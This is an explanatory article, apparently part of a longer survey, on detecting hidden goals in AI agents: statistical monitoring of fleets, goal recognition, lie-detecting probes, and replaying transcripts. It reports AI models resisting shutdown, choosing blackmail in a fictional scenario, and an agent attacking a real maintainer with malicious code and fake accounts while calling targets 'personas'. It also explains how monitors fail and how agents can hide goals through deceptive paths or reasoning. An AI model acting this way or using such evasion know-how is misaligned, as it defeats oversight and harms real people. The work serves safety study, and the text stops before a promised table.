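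Detection still gets easier if the monitor is told what to look for. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, asked language models to spot manipulative responses, such as covert product promotion. When the prompt no longer described the type of manipulation, OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 missed 20% of manipulative responses, up from 12%, and its false alarms rose from 10% to 19%.

### When the evidence per episode is zero

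If an assistant favours its supplier only on very large contracts, records without such contracts contain no evidence of that goal. Each episode is equally likely with or without the goal, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and the combined ratio for a million such episodes is also 1.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a general version of this for models that may react to signs of being tested. If two hypotheses about a model's values lead to the same behaviour in every interaction that a test can produce, no analysis of the results can tell them apart better than guessing, however much data the test collects. A broader test rules out more hypotheses, but others will remain as long as it leaves out some interactions.

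The proof is short because the theorem assumes that such a pair of hypotheses exists. The theorem does not address how often real models fit the worse hypothesis, which is an empirical question. It is more reassuring for someone who monitors real use as well as tests, because if an agent's behaviour matches an honest agent's in every deployed episode, and the records are complete, its hidden goal has not yet changed anything it did.

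If large contracts come up occasionally, the divergence is small but no longer zero. Suppose they make up one task in 10,000, and the biased assistant always picks its favored supplier for them, while an honest one would pick it half the time. Each large contract doubles the odds that the assistant is biased, so ten of them bring the odds to about 1,000 to 1. A monitor who waits for ten to turn up will need about 100,000 episodes, while one who can set realistic tasks of this kind needs only ten.

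### When the honest rate is uncertain

So far we have assumed the monitor knows that an honest assistant would pick the supplier exactly 50% of the time. In practice, the monitor might know only that this rate is between 49% and 51%.

An assistant that picks the supplier 51% of the time could then be honest, or it could have an honest rate of 50% and a bias of one percentage point. More episodes measure the 51% more precisely, but no matter how many there are, they can't separate the two explanations. A monitor who ignores this uncertainty and assumes an honest rate of 50% is worse off, because if the honest rate is really 51%, about 34,500 episodes will typically convince them, at odds of 1,000 to 1, that an honest assistant is biased.

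Radio engineers face a similar limit when they look for a faint signal in noise whose strength they know only roughly. If the signal is too weak compared with the noise, a detector can't be reliable however long it collects data. Tandra and Sahai (2008) call this limit a wall in *SNR Walls for Signal Detection*.

The monitor can still detect larger biases. Even if the honest rate is as high as 51%, the monitor needs only about 423 episodes to recognise a rate of 60%, compared with 343 before. To find smaller biases, the monitor has to learn more about what an honest agent would do. Comparing the assistant with models that have no tie to the supplier helps, but those models have their own tendencies, so a baseline built from three of them could easily be off by more than a percentage point.

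### Correlated episodes

Multiplying likelihood ratios also assumes the episodes are independent. Xie argues that this assumption is hard to justify for deployed language models, because users adapt to earlier responses and earlier results feed into later prompts. One customer's episodes may also share a code base and standing instructions.

The *correlation* between two episodes of the same customer measures how much one reveals about the other, on a scale where 0 means nothing and 1 means everything. If each customer contributes m episodes with correlation ρ, the number needed to estimate the overall rate to a given accuracy grows by a factor of

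1 + (m − 1)ρ

For 100 episodes per customer and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 5.95, so the monitor needs about 2,040 episodes, from some 20 customers, instead of 343. A monitor who stopped at 343 and treated them as independent would report odds of 1,000 to 1 when the evidence supports only about 3 to 1.

Even a correlation of 0.05 limits how much one customer's episodes can reveal about the overall rate. The correlation would be 0.05 if customers' individual rates typically differed from the average of 50% by about 11 points. At that level, 100 episodes from one customer give about as much information about the overall rate as 17 independent episodes, and even a million give no more than 20 independent episodes would. Adding customers is much more useful than collecting more episodes from the same ones.

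### A goal in a small part of the fleet

Pooling works badly when only a few deployments have the hidden goal. Suppose 1% of deployments pick the supplier 60% of the time and the rest do so 50% of the time. The whole fleet then picks the supplier 50.1% of the time, and detecting that difference takes about 3.5 million episodes.

If the monitor can identify the affected 1% of deployments, perhaps because they run a particular version of the model, it needs only 343 episodes from that group. The whole fleet will have run about 34,000 episodes by then, a hundredth of the number needed when all deployments are pooled. Pooling shrinks the bias by a factor of 100, which multiplies the number of episodes needed by 10,000, whereas testing only the affected group multiplies the fleet's total by 100, because one in every 100 episodes comes from that group.

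The monitor may not know which group to look at. If they divide the fleet into 100 groups of equal size and test each one, they have 100 chances of being fooled by luck. They can compensate by requiring odds of 100,000 to 1 instead of 1,000 to 1. This takes about 572 episodes per group, or about 57,000 in all, still far fewer than 3.5 million.

Compensating for a search is harder when the monitor notices a pattern first and defines the group afterwards, because nobody knows how many other patterns the monitor would have noticed. The usual remedy is to test the pattern on data that wasn't used to find it. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) does this when comparing two models. One language model reads some of their responses and proposes a difference in behaviour. Another is given responses to other prompts, without being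 told which model wrote them, and scores how well each response fits the proposed description of either model. If the difference was due to chance, the scores should not separate the two models.

A monitor can also single out a group only if honest groups have similar rates. If honest customers' rates typically vary by 11 points, one customer at 60% is not unusual, no matter how many episodes the monitor has from that customer. A group that spans many customers is more informative because their differences tend to average out.

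### Why most alarms can be false

Many monitors use a detector that reads one transcript at a time and flags the suspicious ones. Such a detector can be accurate and still be wrong in nearly all its alarms. Srivastav and colleagues express the share of alarms that are correct, known as *precision*, as

precision = TPR × π ÷ (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

Here π is the *prevalence*, the share of transcripts that contain what the detector is meant to find. TPR is the share of those transcripts that it flags, and FPR is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags.

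If one transcript in 10,000 is bad, a million transcripts contain 100 bad ones. A detector that catches 90% of bad transcripts and flags 1% of harmless ones would flag 90 of the bad ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 0.9% of its flags would be correct. For half of them to be correct, it would have to flag only about 0.009% of harmless transcripts.

Tests on balanced data hide this problem. In one test by Srivastav and colleagues, where half of the responses were needlessly cautious, 82% of GPT-4.1's alarms were correct. If 5% of the responses had been needlessly cautious and the error rates had stayed the same, about 19% of the alarms would have been correct.

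A low prevalence matters less when the monitor can collect more evidence about the same deployment. Each alarm from the illustrative detector multiplies the odds by 90. If one deployment in 10,000 has a hidden goal that shows in every episode, a single alarm leaves the odds at about 1 to 111, but three alarms in three episodes raise them to about 73 to 1. Starting from odds of 1 to 10,000, a monitor who counts supplier choices needs about 800 episodes to reach 1,000 to 1, compared with 343 from even odds. Both calculations require false alarms to be independent, and they often aren't. If a harmless transcript sets off the detector because a customer's project is odd, the customer's next transcript probably will too.

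Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 of his patients, is a real example of this. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes one of them, an 81-year-old woman with a bad chest, whom relatives found dead on her sofa in January 1986. It took 16 years for anyone to conclude that Shipman had killed her. If anyone had been collecting the necessary data, a CUSUM chart of the deaths among his patients, adjusted for their expected risk, would have raised an alarm at the end of 1985, before she died and 13 years before his arrest.

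Comparing Shipman with other local doctors also gave a good estimate of the scale of the killing. It put the excess deaths among his patients aged 65 or over at 224, almost exactly the number of victims of that age that the public inquiry later confirmed.

When researchers applied CUSUM charts to 1,009 family doctors, adjusting for the number of doctors tested and for unmeasured differences between their patients, 12 doctors crossed the alarm threshold, including Shipman, who had murdered patients. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. More years of data would not have cleared these doctors, because the care home deaths would have kept raising their rates. Spiegelhalter and Best recommend such charts only for screening, followed by a careful investigation of each alarm.

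A monitor can also count a detector's alarms across the fleet without relying on any single alarm being correct. In the illustration, the alarm rate would be 1% for a fleet with no bad transcripts and 1.0089% for one with the hidden goal. Detecting that difference takes about 17 million independent transcripts. The monitor would also have to know the detector's false-alarm rate to within a few thousandths of a percentage point, which seems unrealistic because that rate depends on what users ask.

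### Fleets with several goals

The copies in a fleet may also have different goals. Pooling their records and inferring a single reward function can then produce a goal that none of them has.

Suppose half the deployments favour supplier A and pick it 90% of the time, and the other half favour supplier B just as strongly. Across all deployments, each supplier gets half the choices. An observer who assumes a single goal will conclude that the agents are indifferent.

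An observer who sees only one choice from each deployment can't distinguish this fleet from an honest one, and the KL divergence is zero. With two choices from each, the observer can check how often they agree. Honest deployments agree half the time and biased ones 82% of the time, so about 31 deployments are enough for odds of 1,000 to 1. The correlation between choices from the same deployment makes pooled episodes less informative about the average, but here it is evidence that the deployments have different goals.

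IRL researchers have developed methods for records that mix several goals, or *intentions*, without labels showing which goal the agent was pursuing. *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) applies one to a radar that alternates between tasks with different rewards. The method, expectation-maximisation, starts with a guess at each reward function. It calculates the probability that each trajectory came from each reward, re-estimates the rewards with the trajectories weighted by those probabilities, and repeats until the estimates stabilise. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) also estimates how likely the agent is to switch from one goal to another.

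The observer rarely knows how many goals there are. The radar study starts with too many goals and merges those that lead to similar behaviour, while Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer the number from the data. Expectation-maximisation can also settle on a poor answer if its starting guess is bad. To avoid this, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, first group the trajectories by their features. They prove that this starting point is close to the best set of rewards if the different kinds of behaviour are far enough apart.

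A subtle hidden goal is unlikely to meet that condition. If one group of deployments picks a supplier 90% of the time and the other picks it 10% of the time, an observer can easily separate them after a few choices from each deployment. If the rates are 60% and 50%, the observer needs hundreds of choices from a single deployment to tell which group it belongs to, and most customers may never give their deployment that many comparable tasks.

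## Experiments that read a goal from one episode

Telling a biased assistant from an honest one can take hundreds of episodes when each episode contains only one choice of supplier. A single longer episode can be enough if the observer starts with a short list of possible goals, a version of the problem that researchers call *goal recognition*. For example, someone watching a passenger cross an airport only has to work out which gate the passenger is heading for, without choosing among all the reward functions that would fit the same walk.

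### From a path to a probability

The observer lists the candidate goals and gives each a prior probability. They then work out how likely the observed path would be under each goal, multiply this by that goal's prior, and rescale the results to add up to one.

The hard part is working out how likely the path is. In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) used a planner, software that finds an optimal plan, meaning the most efficient sequence of actions leading to a goal. They kept every goal for which the observed actions fitted at least one optimal plan and ruled out the rest. One wasted step could therefore rule out every goal, including the true one.

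A year later, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner replaced this verdict with a probability. The planner runs twice for each goal, once to find the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and once to find the cheapest plan that doesn't. If Δ is the cost with those actions minus the cost without them, then

P(path | goal) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(βΔ))

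where β sets how strongly the agent prefers cheap plans.

Suppose an agent moves around a grid one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and each move costs 1. Goal M is four squares straight above the start. Goal L is two squares to the left of M, and goal R is two squares to the right. The three goals have equal priors, and β is 1.

The agent first moves up. It can reach M in four moves if it starts this way, but needs six if it doesn't, because it has to step aside and back. Δ is therefore −2, and the probability of the move is 0.88. L and R each take six moves either way, so for both Δ is 0 and the probability is 0.5. Dividing each probability by their total of 1.88 gives M a 47% chance of being the goal and the other two 27% each.

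If the agent then moves left twice, the probabilities change as follows.

| Moves so far | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Up | 27% | 47% | 27% |
| Up, left | 68% | 16% | 16% |
| Up, left, left | 93% | 3% | 3% |

After three moves, the observer can be fairly sure that the agent is going to L, although it is only halfway there. All three moves lie on a shortest route to L, but they would add four moves to a trip to M or R.

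L's 93% probability depends on the observer's list of goals and prior as well as the path. Suppose the list leaves out a fourth goal, four squares to the left of the start and one up. The three moves fit this goal as well as they fit L, so adding it cuts L's probability to 48%. If the observer instead keeps the original list but has seen the agent go to R in 90% of earlier episodes, and to L and M in 5% each, L's probability after the same three moves is 59%.

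The formula also ignores how many short plans lead to each goal. If the agent keeps going straight up, the probability of M stays at 47%, because each move still fits a shortest route to L and another to R. But only three of the 15 shortest routes to L begin with three moves up. An observer who assumed that the agent picks a shortest route at random would give M a probability of 71% after those three moves. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this problem and describe their formula as an approximation.

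The method can still infer the goal when the agent makes mistakes. In one example, an agent crosses an 11-by-11 grid to one of six goals by a route that is not the shortest to any of them. The 2009 method would rule out all six. Under the new method, three goals are about equally likely at first, two lead after seven steps, and only the true goal is left after 11.

They also tested it on six kinds of problem. In one, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. When the observer saw a tenth of the agent's actions, the true word was always among the most likely, but on average five other words tied with it. Seeing half the actions cut the average tie to 2.2 words. In a kitchen with three possible goals, an observer who saw every action was still left with an average of about 1.5 equally likely goals. The conditions were favourable because the true goal was always on the observer's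 list of possible goals and the observer knew the rules of the environment.

### How people infer goals from paths

People seem to reason in a similar way. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, and told them the dot was an alien heading for one of the goals. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The researchers compared the ratings for 99 animations with the output of a model that applies Bayes' rule to a soft-optimal agent.

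In some mazes, a wall stood between the dot and goals A and B. When the wall was solid, participants rated A and B about equally until the dot had passed it, because the shortest routes to both were the same up to that point. When the wall had a gap, they rated B much lower as soon as the dot started going around, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. The dot's movements were the same in both mazes, but the gap made them better evidence of its goal by adding an option that the dot didn't take.

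Sometimes the dot went around the wall but then turned towards B, and participants quickly changed their minds. The version of the model that best matched their ratings allowed the alien to change its goal along the way. A version with a fixed goal could explain such a turn only as an error.

Baker and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a woman who is walking down the street, then stops, turns around and runs the other way. This one episode is consistent with her behaving erratically, changing her mind, or having finished an errand, such as posting a letter. If she did the same thing at the same mailbox every morning, the errand would be much more likely than the other two explanations.

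The match between the ratings and the model shows how people infer goals, but it doesn't show that their inferences are right. If a person and a model consider only the same three goals, they will make the same mistake when the dot is going somewhere else.

### How long an agent can hide its goal

In some environments, an agent can go a long way before its path reveals its goal. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) measures this with *worst-case distinctiveness*, the largest number of steps an agent can take while its path still fits a shortest route to at least two goals. In the grid example it is four, because a path straight up fits a shortest route to each of the three goals until the agent reaches M.

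Keren and colleagues give the example of an airport hall with one entrance and two gates, one for domestic flights and one for international flights. A passenger can walk four steps before having to turn towards one gate or the other. Keren and colleagues show that a single well-placed barrier reduces the four steps to zero, so that the passenger's first step reveals the gate, without lengthening the shortest walk to either gate. Someone who controls the environment may therefore learn more about passengers' goals by moving one barrier than by watching many more passengers.

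Once an agent has taken more steps than the worst-case distinctiveness, at most one goal on the list still fits. If none fits, the agent has wasted a step or is going somewhere that isn't on the list.

This guarantee applies only if the agent takes a shortest route, its actions have predictable effects and the observer sees everything. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* drops the last condition. It counts how many steps an agent can take before its observed steps reveal its goal, and places sensors to lower that number. The same problem arises with AI agents when logs record only some of their work.

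An agent that wants to mislead the observer won't take a shortest route. Research on deceptive path planning covers such agents, and *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* extends worst-case distinctiveness to agents that take longer routes, whether intentionally or naively.

On the grid, an agent that wants to reach R could first walk to L and then cross over to R, which takes ten moves instead of six. Its first six moves look exactly like those of an agent going to L, and when it arrives at L, the formula gives only a 3% chance that its goal is R. The formula treats detours as mistakes, and an agent would rarely make this one by accident, but agents that take the detour deliberately need not be rare.

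An observer who suspects deception should therefore rule out a goal only when the agent can no longer reach it within its limits. Suppose the agent has to finish within eight moves. After moving up and left, it can still reach R in time, but after the second move left it can't, so the observer can rule out R however devious the agent is. Tight limits on time, money or computing power can also help, by leaving the agent too little for detours.

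Such limits do little against the assistant that secretly promotes a supplier, because it needs hardly any extra steps. The project needs some email service anyway, so an honest assistant and a biased one can take the same steps except for the choice of service. If the favoured supplier is also the best one, they can take the same steps throughout.

### Priors learned from earlier episodes

Many methods that infer a goal from a single episode get their prior from other episodes. In *meta-IRL*, the observer first learns a starting estimate from many related tasks with different rewards, then needs to adjust it only slightly for each new task.

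Liu and Zhu (2024), in *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use such an estimate to infer a reward while an episode is still going on. Their method updates the reward after every step. If θ stands for the numbers that define the reward, θ̄ for their values in the learned starting estimate and w for the weight on that estimate, the method tries to keep this quantity small, summed over the steps so far:

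γᵗ × [−log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) + (w/2) ‖θ − θ̄‖²]

The logarithm penalises rewards that make the observed action unlikely, and the other term penalises rewards far from the starting estimate. An unfinished episode also leaves out what happens later, which may be the reason for the agent's actions so far. The method therefore simulates how the agent would continue under the current estimate and compares the completed episode with one simulated from the beginning.

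In one experiment, the agent was a simulated running robot that tried to keep to a target speed. The method first learned from 50 robots with other target speeds, then watched a single episode of 1,000 steps. After 400 steps, it could control the robot nearly as well as the expert. Without the 50 earlier tasks, it needed more than 900. Results were similar for a simulated investor trading on real share prices from 2021. The method did about as well as the investor after 140 of 252 trading days, while the version without the earlier tasks had not caught up by the end of the year.

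These experiments only loosely count as inferring a goal from one episode, because each of the 50 earlier tasks came with a batch of episodes. Liu and Zhu also mostly measure how well the learned policy performs, which doesn't show that the method found the agent's own reward.

A prior learned from ordinary agents could also make an observer miss an unusual goal. In the experiments, the new agent's reward came from the middle of the range covered by the earlier tasks. An observer who learned the prior from honest assistants would start by assuming a biased assistant is honest, and the method would penalise every move away from that assumption. The factor γᵗ makes this worse if the agent reveals its goal late in the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, step 400 gets less than 2% of the first step's weight.

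An observer can also learn an agent's habits from earlier episodes. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes someone who leaves home for either a grocery store to the northeast or an office to the southeast. They could walk to the store by going east and then north, or north and then east, but they always go north first because they like the park there. If they set off east, they are probably going to the office. An observer who considers only the length of the routes would treat the store and the office as equally likely.

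GRAIL learns a separate policy for each candidate goal from earlier episodes of agents pursuing it. It then compares the actions in a new, unfinished episode with those each policy would take and picks the closest match. Elhadad and colleagues tested a version of the park example on a small grid with two goals. After 20 to 40% of a path, GRAIL always picked the right goal. Another method, GRAQL, scored between 0.3 and 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. GRAQL learns how to reach each goal by trial and error, so it has no information about the agent's habits.

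The table shows scores on the same scale for harder tests with six possible goals. In half the tests, the agent made pointless turns before each action. GRAIL appears in two versions, one that copies the earlier episodes and one that trains against a classifier until its behaviour resembles them.

| Agent's behaviour | Share of path seen | GRAQL | GRAIL, copying | GRAIL, with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
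| Shortest path | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Shortest path | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Pointless turns | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Pointless turns | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

GRAIL's advantage is largest when the agent has odd habits. GRAQL did slightly better than GRAIL when agents took the shortest path and there were only two or four goals. The scores varied a lot between tests, so the smaller differences in the table may not mean much.

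GRAIL needed only seven earlier episodes per goal on these grids, but an observer who suspects a hidden goal may not have any. To collect such episodes, the observer would have to know which goals to look for and then find or build agents that have those goals. Elhadad and colleagues point out that GRAIL can't recognise a goal that isn't on its list.

### Written reasoning in a transcript

Unlike an agent moving through a grid, many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and an observer can use that reasoning to infer their goals. For example, an assistant might write that it will choose a supplier because it wants that supplier to earn more. If an honest assistant would almost never write this, that one sentence could be stronger evidence of the assistant's goal than thousands of its supplier choices.

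The absence of such a sentence is weaker evidence, and training can weaken it further. If a developer accidentally penalises a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, the model could learn to stop mentioning them without taking fewer of them.

Suppose the model leaves 10% of its shortcuts unmentioned before the penalty and 40% after it, and never mentions a shortcut it doesn't take. Reasoning that doesn't mention a shortcut then cuts the odds that the model took one by a factor of 10 before the penalty, but only by a factor of 2.5 after it. An observer who didn't know about the penalty would be too confident that the model was behaving well, and reading more transcripts would not correct this.

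Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) write in *Telling FIBS* that developers have accidentally put pressure on models' written reasoning many times. They add that models are becoming more capable without any written reasoning, which may leave an observer little to read.

A long transcript can contain evidence that no single step reveals. For example, an assistant might read at step 12 that a rival supplier is cheaper, then tell the user at step 340 that it is more expensive. *Trajectory Reasoning through Adaptive Cross-Step Evidence Aggregation* (June 2026) presents TRACE, a method for linking evidence across distant steps of one long run.

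### Evidence from inside the model

Another approach uses a model's *activations*, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes to detect when a model says something it believes is false. Their training dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts. Nearly every transcript shows on its own whether the model is lying, for example because the model contradicts something it has just read.

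The researchers then tried the probes on lies that a reader could not detect. They used eight versions of one language model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. They asked each version about its own goal and about goals it didn't have. Each version denied having any of these goals, so the same answer could be a lie from one version and the truth from another. The researchers removed the written reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?", and compared the probes' scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

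The measure of success was how often a randomly chosen lie scored higher than a randomly chosen honest denial. A probe that guessed would score 50%. The results were between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight versions, and 81% and 83% for two others. Cooney and colleagues had built seven of the eight versions and had earlier found that probes didn't work on them.

It isn't clear that the probes were necessary. Hollinsworth and colleagues also checked how much probability the model gave to admitting the lie rather than denying it. This simpler method had a median result of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for their most complex probe.

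The probes also worked on lies that the researchers had not planted. Models developed in China often give false answers to politically sensitive questions. When the researchers tested six such models on 90 of these questions, the probes scored at least 98% on all but the smallest model.

One of the eight versions is much like the supplier's secret salesman. If its instructions identify the user as a business customer, it steers anyone who asks about renting computer chips towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider. It behaves normally for free users. When the researchers asked about its goal in the business setting, a probe caught 94% of its false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of its honest ones.

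One flag from this probe would multiply the odds of a hidden goal by 47, far more than a single choice of supplier could. But if only one model in 10,000 had such a goal, the odds after a flag would still be about 1 to 213. The observer also has to ask about the right goal, so the probe, like goal recognition, needs a list of candidate goals.

The researchers also tested probes on agents that were given an ordinary task and, in some episodes, told to carry out a secret side task as well. A probe scored each step. In one set of 700 episodes, the best probe ranked a step from the side task above a harmless step 98.7% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the best language model that read only the agent's actions. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the agent's activations could reflect the secret instructions it had read, whereas the language model did not see the agent's system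 prompt.

False alarms are a bigger problem in a long episode than these figures suggest. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps and the errors are independent, an honest agent that takes 100 steps has a 63% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that false alarms may make the probes hard to use in practice.

This kind of probe is also limited to what the model believes at the time. The worst result, 63%, was for a version trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. The researchers argue that this version didn't necessarily believe it had that goal when they asked. When they first put an example of the behaviour into the conversation, the figure rose to 93%.

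The Bird Labs model showed the same weakness. When its instructions said the user was on the free plan, the probe caught only 2% of its false denials, the same rate at which it flagged honest denials. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a persona for free users that doesn't believe it has a hidden goal. One conversation in the business setting would probably be enough to raise an alarm, but an observer could ask the free version about Bird Labs a thousand times and learn almost nothing.

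## Experiments that re-run one episode under changed conditions

Changing what the Bird Labs model's instructions said about the user was enough for a probe to detect its lies. Investigators can make the same kind of change partway through a past episode by restarting the agent from a chosen point in its transcript, altering one detail and seeing what it does instead. This is rarely possible with people because they remember the first attempt.

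### How a replay works

A language model's next action depends on its weights, its settings and its input text. An investigator who has all three can return the agent to the point just before a decision as many times as they like. Generating new continuations from that point is called *resampling*. The outside world is harder to restore, so if the agent was using live websites or dealing with people, the investigator has to simulate their responses, usually with another language model.

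The investigator cuts the transcript just before the decision and lists possible explanations for it. They look for a change that would affect the agent's behavior differently depending on which explanation is right, sample many continuations with and without that change, and compare how often the agent takes the original action.

An assistant that keeps choosing one email supplier might be seeking the best service, repeating a familiar name or serving the supplier's owner. Two changes to the transcript would distinguish between these explanations.

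| Explanation | The usual supplier lacks a feature the job needs | The usual supplier has closed, and its owner runs one of two equally good new services |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the best service | Drops it | Picks either |
| Repeats a familiar name | Often still picks it | Picks either |
| Serves the owner | Looks for an excuse to keep it | Picks the owner's new service |

Suppose 24 of 40 continuations of the original transcript pick the usual supplier, but only 6 of 40 do once it lacks the feature. The rate has fallen by 45 percentage points. For two rates p₁ and p₂ from n₁ and n₂ continuations, the standard error of the difference is

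√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

which is 9.6 points here, so the 95% interval for the fall runs from about 26 to 64 points. Smaller effects take many more runs. An investigator needs about 370 continuations of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 45% to 35%. With 25 of each, they could reliably detect only differences of about 40 points.

Resampling an episode is useful even when its conditions stay the same, because the recorded behaviour may have been unusually good or bad by chance. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. One internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real, but when Anthropic resampled the episode, the model kept attacking in most of the other continuations.

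Each altered transcript is in effect a new environment, and observing the agent in a second environment can distinguish between goals that fit its behavior in the first equally well. An investigator can therefore use one recorded episode to observe the agent in several environments of their choosing.

### Self-preservation or confusion

Investigators can also restart an episode from the beginning with different instructions. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind did this with an experiment by Palisade Research. Palisade had given models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer might shut down before they finished. The instructions asked the models to allow the shutdown, but some disabled it and carried on.

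A model might resist shutdown because it has the goal of continuing to run, or because its instructions don't make clear whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown matters more. Clearer instructions should remove the resistance if unclear ones caused it, but they give a model with the goal of continuing to run no new reason to allow the shutdown.

When Rajamanoharan and Nanda explicitly told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting. Gemini also complied every time the researchers removed the conflict and asked it to shut down in the middle of a task.

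This is good evidence that these models had no wish to survive strong enough to override a clear order. A weaker wish could still decide what a model does when its instructions conflict. Researchers could test for one by keeping the instructions equally clear and varying what the shutdown means for the model. Palisade's later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, reports that resistance depended on both how strongly the prompt evoked self-preservation and how clear the instructions were. Some models, including Grok 4, interfered with the shutdown even when the instructions explicitly told them not to. Confusion may therefore explain what Rajamanoharan and Nanda saw, but not every case of resistance.

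### Editing the agent's reasoning

An investigator can change what the agent wrote to itself as well as what it read. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applies resampling to written reasoning. One case is a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant with the means to blackmail an executive learns that a company plans to replace it. Models that choose blackmail sometimes write about their own survival first. These sentences had little effect on whether the model went on to blackmail anyone, though someone reading a single transcript would naturally take them as the motive.

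Macar and colleagues also show how such edits can mislead. A sentence that a researcher inserts into the reasoning may be one that the model would almost never write. Inserted sentences had smaller and less stable effects than sentences of the same kind that the model wrote itself, which the researchers obtained by resampling until one appeared. If a sentence is deleted, the model may write the same thought again a few lines later, so the researchers kept resampling until the thought stopped coming back. Important statements about the model's plan were hard to remove, but removing them had large effects.

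### The July 2026 incident

The largest published replay of a real episode began with a security test run in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI was testing whether AI agents could retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated computer network. It had deliberately left the agents' internet access on and some safety filters off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 by its model Mythos 5, a rate of 21% (95% interval about 11% to 35%).

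In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted. In its reasoning, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

The model may have honestly mistaken real targets for simulated ones, in which case it should stop attacking them once the evidence is clear. Or it may have been willing to attack anyone if that seemed to help with the task, and called the targets simulated to make the attack acceptable. Both explanations fit the transcript. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, August 2026) reported that AISI's researchers did not yet know how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

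### What AISI changed

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) details an investigation introduced in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). During long tasks, when the agent's transcript grows too long for the model, a summary replaces it, a process called *compaction*. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited it and restarted the model from there. Another model simulated the internet, so nothing the agent did could reach a real person.

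The researchers first replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications in random combinations. Some made it clearer that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the exercise. Others stated that the maintainer was not an authorised target, that the attack would affect real people and that it would not lead to the flag. The researchers ran 225 continuations for each of ten models, with 25 at each of nine levels from no clarifications to all 16. They also stopped the models and asked them directly about the maintainer.

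With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 would describe the attack as harmful and out of scope more than half the time. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, so the underlying rate is at least 89% with 95% confidence. Järviniemi and colleagues count preparing for a further attack as continuing. When they also added a section with an order not to attack, the model continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 31%).

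The sharp fall in the last case shows that the model could act on what the summary contained, so it seems much less likely that Mythos 5 made an honest mistake by overlooking the 16 clarifications. But the edited summary still contained a ranked list of next steps that included the attack, so some of the persistence may come from following a plan that looked like the model's own.

The researchers believe that Mythos 5 was engaging in "motivated reasoning", meaning that the conclusion it needed shaped how it read the evidence. They found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the claim that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 argued that the project must be a trap because it contained an instruction file for an AI coding tool, although many human developers keep such files.

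One-sided errors can also have an innocent cause. Most of what an agent meets in a security exercise is simulated, so an agent that assumes this from the start will err mostly in that direction. But a fixed assumption would not explain why the model's answers changed during the attack. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked about the maintainer after every turn, and Mythos 5 claimed more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. Another model judged the evidence the agent had gathered in the meantime. This evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, neither way in six, and in favour of a link in only one.

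None of this suggests a hidden goal. The researchers think the most likely motive is finishing the assigned task, though they say this is hard to analyse.

### Starting an attack and continuing one

All the models in AISI's main comparison except Opus 5.5 often continued the attack even when they said it would harm real people. But only Mythos 5 had started the attack. The others were continuing from a summary of its work.

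Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios in which the agent had failed at a security challenge but had not yet begun to attack an outsider. For each model, the table shows the share of runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it didn't try.

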